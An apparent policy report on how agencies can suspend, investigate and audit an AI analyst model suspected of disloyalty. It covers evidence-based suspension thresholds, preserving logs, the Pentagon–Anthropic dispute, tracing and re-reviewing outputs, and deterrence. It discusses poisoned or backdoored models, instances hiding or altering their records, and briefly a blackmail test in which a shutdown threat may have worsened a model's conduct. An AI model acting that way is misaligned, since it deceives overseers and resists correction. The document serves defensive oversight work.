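An agency can stop a suspect model and still watch how it behaves, which is impossible with a person. The agency pauses the working instance, then runs a copy on an isolated machine with made-up intelligence reports. The copy may recognise the simulation, and an outsider who planted a flaw in the model may notice that the original has stopped working, but no more secrets are at risk during the investigation.

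Pistillo and colleagues ask for written grounds for disqualifying a model but do not supply them. The proposal in the table below matches the size of the suspension to the evidence.

| Evidence | What to stop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One unexplained act outside the task | That instance | The cause may be a planted instruction or a bad note in memory |
| An instance hides or alters its records | That instance, and the release of its recent work | Investigators can no longer rely on its account |
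| Unrelated instances do the same thing | Every instance of that configuration | They probably share the cause |
| A fresh instance with no memory repeats the act on ordinary material | Every instance with those weights | The fault is probably in the weights |
| The supplier reports a planted flaw in a related model | Sensitive work by the whole lineage | The flaw may have passed to relatives |

Pausing one instance disrupts so little work that weak evidence should be enough to justify it, but stopping all of them is much more disruptive. Let *p* be the chance that every copy has the fault, *H* the harm from another day of faulty work, and *C* the harm from a day without the model. Stopping everything is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If a day of disloyal analysis would do 20 times as much harm as a day without AI analysis, the threshold is 5%. In the earlier example, where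 half the risk lay in the weights, finding one disloyal instance put *p* at about 50%, so the agency should have stopped all of them.

Nobody can measure *H* and *C* precisely, but officials can argue about them before an incident. During one, the people who depend on the model will tend to overstate *C*.

### What to preserve and who may restore access

Investigators should first save the evidence that will disappear soonest. An instance's working context vanishes when its session ends, so the monitoring software should copy the context before pausing the instance. Stored memory comes next, because other processes may overwrite it. Investigators should then save the logs, the documents as they stood when the model read them, the instructions and tool settings, and the software that ran the model. The weights change least, but a supplier that hosts the model may retire them or restrict access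 to them, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. The contract should therefore require the supplier to keep every version the agency has used.

Storing AI logs is cheap. If a complete record of one task takes two megabytes, records of 1.8 million tasks take 3.6 terabytes, which fits on one large disk. Guarding a file that contains so many secrets is expensive. The loss of flight records after six months hampered the search for Montes. Similarly, an agency that keeps AI logs for 90 days could not examine a fault it discovered in the fourth month.

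An official who neither uses the model's output nor sells the model should decide whether to restore access. The office that lost its analysts can explain how the suspension affects its work, but it should not make the decision. Before restoring access, the official should have a written finding on the cause, evidence that the repair works, and results from fresh tests. If investigators never find the cause, the official can still restore limited access, but should record doing so as an accepted risk.

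A model has no career to protect, so it doesn't need a right of appeal for its own sake. The supplier should still have a chance to respond, because it may know why the model behaved as it did. The agency can suspend the model's access first and hear from the supplier within days.

### Losing the whole workforce at once

Suppose an agency has 1,000 instances of one model, each producing 20 items a day. Suspending the weights removes 20,000 items a day. If a person needed half an hour for each item, replacing one day's output would take 1,250 eight-hour shifts. The 60 human analysts proposed earlier could produce 960 items a day, about 5% of the total, so the agency needs to decide beforehand which items to keep producing.

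A second model can cover more of the work if the agency has already cleared it and has the computing capacity to run it. In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), the head of a government contractor estimates that certifying a replacement for an existing military system could take 12 to 18 months. A standby model should therefore always do a small share of the real work, to keep its approval current and its users in practice. It should also come from a separate lineage, because a related model may share the flaw that stopped the first. The agency could rehearse by switching off the main model for a day every few months.

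An agency can also lose access to a model that has not misbehaved. The Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). During that period, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some NSA offices could no longer use Mythos 5.

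### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how long an organisation can take to stop using a model after its leaders order it to. Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks. In contract talks, the company insisted that Claude not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it must be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose.

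On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and gave the Pentagon six months to phase out its technology. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in the campaign.

The Pentagon allowed exceptions within days. Newsmax's *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes a 6 March memo that allowed exemptions for critical work where "no viable alternative exists". Under the memo, officials also had to remove the company's products first from systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. According to Military Times, some staff delayed complying, and others prepared to return to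 Claude once the dispute ended. Some who complied went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, kept using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to an April Axios report cited by Pistillo and colleagues. In June, Ferreira (2026) relayed a claim in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. These are press reports about secret work, so the details are uncertain. But according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, Judge Rita Lin, in California, cited the government's use of Mythos as a reason to doubt that its security concerns were sincere.

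In March Lin wrote that a Pentagon with real security concerns "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that the department said on 5 October that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", 220 days after the order and more than a month after the deadline. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude for analysis and intelligence gathering the week before. One cause of the delay was that Claude was built into Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence.

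The courts have split because the government used two different laws. On 27 August Lin struck down the designation under one of them as retaliation for the company's public criticism. She also found that Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. She found too that the company could have "readily dispelled" the Pentagon's misunderstanding of the technology, which is a practical reason to hear from the supplier whether or not the law requires it.

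On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), it held that a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". US definitions of an insider threat treat intent in much the same way.

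As of 20 November 2026, the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using its products. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing.

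The case is an imperfect guide to an emergency because the dispute was over contract terms and a supplier's influence, many users thought Claude was the best tool available, and the Pentagon had chosen a gradual withdrawal. Officials with evidence that a model was disloyal would probably have moved faster, but they would still have had to find every product that contained it. An agency can take an officer's badge in an afternoon, but it can block a model that quickly only if it has a current list of the systems that use the model and a way to cut them all off.

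Some of the model's work would also outlast the ban. A contracts lawyer told Reuters that companies may struggle to prove that their software contains no code from Anthropic.

### Estimates that nobody can recall

Finished analysis also outlasts the model that shaped it. By the time anyone finds the fault, a minister may have acted on an estimate, other analysts may have cited it, an allied service may have based its own judgment on it, and officials may have moved a satellite to watch the wrong border. Patching the model undoes none of this, so Graves wants a damage assessment to cover the analysis the model shaped as well as the secrets it could have leaked.

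Agencies withdraw reports, but a warning about a source does not automatically reach everyone who relies on that source's reporting. In May 2002 the DIA issued a notice that an Iraqi defector was a fabricator, but it did not recall his reporting. The presidential commission on Iraq's weapons found in 2005 that his claims were still used in the national estimate of October 2002 and in Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003.

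To do better with an AI analyst, an agency needs records that lead from the model to the reader:

- For each item, the instance and exact configuration that produced it, with the date and the task.
- The documents the model found, opened and used, in the versions it saw.
- The people who opened the item, and the text they kept or changed.
- The finished products that drew on it, and the later products that cited those.
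- Everyone who received a finished product, including allied services.

The hardest link to trace is between the summaries an officer read and the papers the officer wrote. An officer may read a model's summary on Monday and draw on it in a paper on Thursday without quoting it. The document system can list every summary the officer opened in the month before writing the paper, including many that had no effect on it. For a damage assessment, listing too many summaries is better than listing too few, because a reviewer can dismiss the irrelevant ones but would not know to examine a missing one.

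### Running old tasks again

If the agency has kept the original documents and instructions, it can give a past task to a model from another lineage and compare the results. It cannot check a human analyst's work this way, because colleagues redoing the task would remember the outcome, such as whether an attack came. A model can have the same problem if it was trained on text written after the events, so the replacement's training data should end before the date of the task.

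A different answer from the replacement model does not show that the first was wrong. The agency should also rerun the suspect model on an isolated machine to see how much its answers vary by chance. If it disagrees with its own earlier work on 8% of tasks, and the replacement disagrees with that work on 10%, most of the replacement's disagreements are ordinary variation. The agency should then check whether the suspect model's original answers on the disputed tasks favour one country or leave out one kind of report. A person has to decide which answer the evidence supports.

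The two models may also agree because they share a flaw, so people should read some of the tasks on which they agree.

### Sorting 1.8 million items

Suppose the agency discovers the fault after 90 days. By then its 1,000 instances, each producing 20 items a day, have produced 1.8 million items. Reading them all at half an hour each would take 900,000 hours, or almost 490 people working full-time for a year. The agency can instead rank the items by how far they spread. The group sizes below are invented.

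| Influence | Items | Check | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached a senior decision-maker or led to action | 1,800 | People review every item, at two hours each | 3,600 |
| Contributed to another finished product | 36,000 | Another model repeats every task; people read the 3,600 disagreements and 400 of the agreements | 2,000 |
| Somebody opened it, but it has no known link to a product | 360,000 | People read a random 3,000 | 1,500 |
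| Nobody opened it | 1,402,200 | People read a random 1,000 | 500 |

The total is 7,600 hours, or about two months of work for 25 people. Reviewers should start with decisions that are still reversible, so an estimate behind next week's negotiation is more urgent than one behind a strike that has already happened.

Reviewers can use the samples to estimate how many seriously distorted items may remain. If they find none among the 3,000 items from the third group, the 95% upper bound is about 0.1%, or 360 items in the whole group. If they find six, the best estimate is 720, with a 95% range from about 260 to 1,570. They should then look for what the six have in common and pull every item that shares it.

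Random sampling is poor at finding a narrow fault. If the model slanted only 100 of the 360,000 items, all about one disputed island, the sample has a 43% chance of containing none of them. The agency should therefore also check every item on the subjects a hostile service would care most about, however few people opened it.

All of this depends on records of who opened what. Without them, the agency cannot tell the 1,800 most important items from the rest and has to guess from the titles. The amount to review also grows quickly, since the copies would produce as many items in 13 days as the Inspector General's team had pages to read about Montes.

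When reviewers find a distorted judgment, the agency should send a corrected version to everyone who received the original and explain what changed. Only announcing that the judgment has been withdrawn leaves readers with the old conclusion and nothing to replace it.

### Deterrence and accountability

Punishment protects secrets partly by deterring others. An officer tempted to sell a document knows that Montes received 25 years in prison and Jack Teixeira 15. Fear of discovery also deters people, and it kept Montes from carrying papers out.

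Researchers have not established that comparable deterrence works on models. Developers penalise bad conduct in training, but that changes the model's weights, whereas deterrence is supposed to leave a person's wishes alone and make acting on them too risky. A threat might make a model behave worse, as the planned shutdown may have done in Anthropic's blackmail test. An agency could measure the effect by giving a model the same 2,000 tasks with and without a warning that investigators will read its logs. If the warning reduced bad acts, it would be worth keeping, although the model might only be following a hint about what its users want.

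Martin and Mercer propose deterring hostile services instead. The agency would try to persuade them that it would block and publicly expose any attempt to insert, recruit or manipulate an AI insider. This makes sense because the people in those services can weigh the risk. An agency could announce that it audits training data and checks the origin of model weights, without revealing how.

The economics favour the attacker, however. Suppose a hostile service spends $10,000 on an attempt to poison a model and would gain $100 million from success. If failure has no other consequences, the attempt is worthwhile unless the chance of success is below 1 in 10,000, and present audits miss far too many planted flaws for defenders to guarantee that. Deterrence must therefore depend on fear of exposure or retaliation. That requires investigators to prove who planted the flaw, which is difficult when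 the poisoned text came from an anonymous web page.

Martin and Mercer say it is unclear whether an AI system could be held accountable in any meaningful sense, and that nobody has agreed who should answer for it in the meantime. An agency can settle part of this by recording who approved each configuration, who widened the system's access and who released each product. Its contract can require the supplier to disclose known flaws and help assess the damage. But if officials expect blame for every fault they report, some will keep quiet, as Teixeira's colleagues did, so the agency should punish concealment much more severely than an honest mistake in approving a model.
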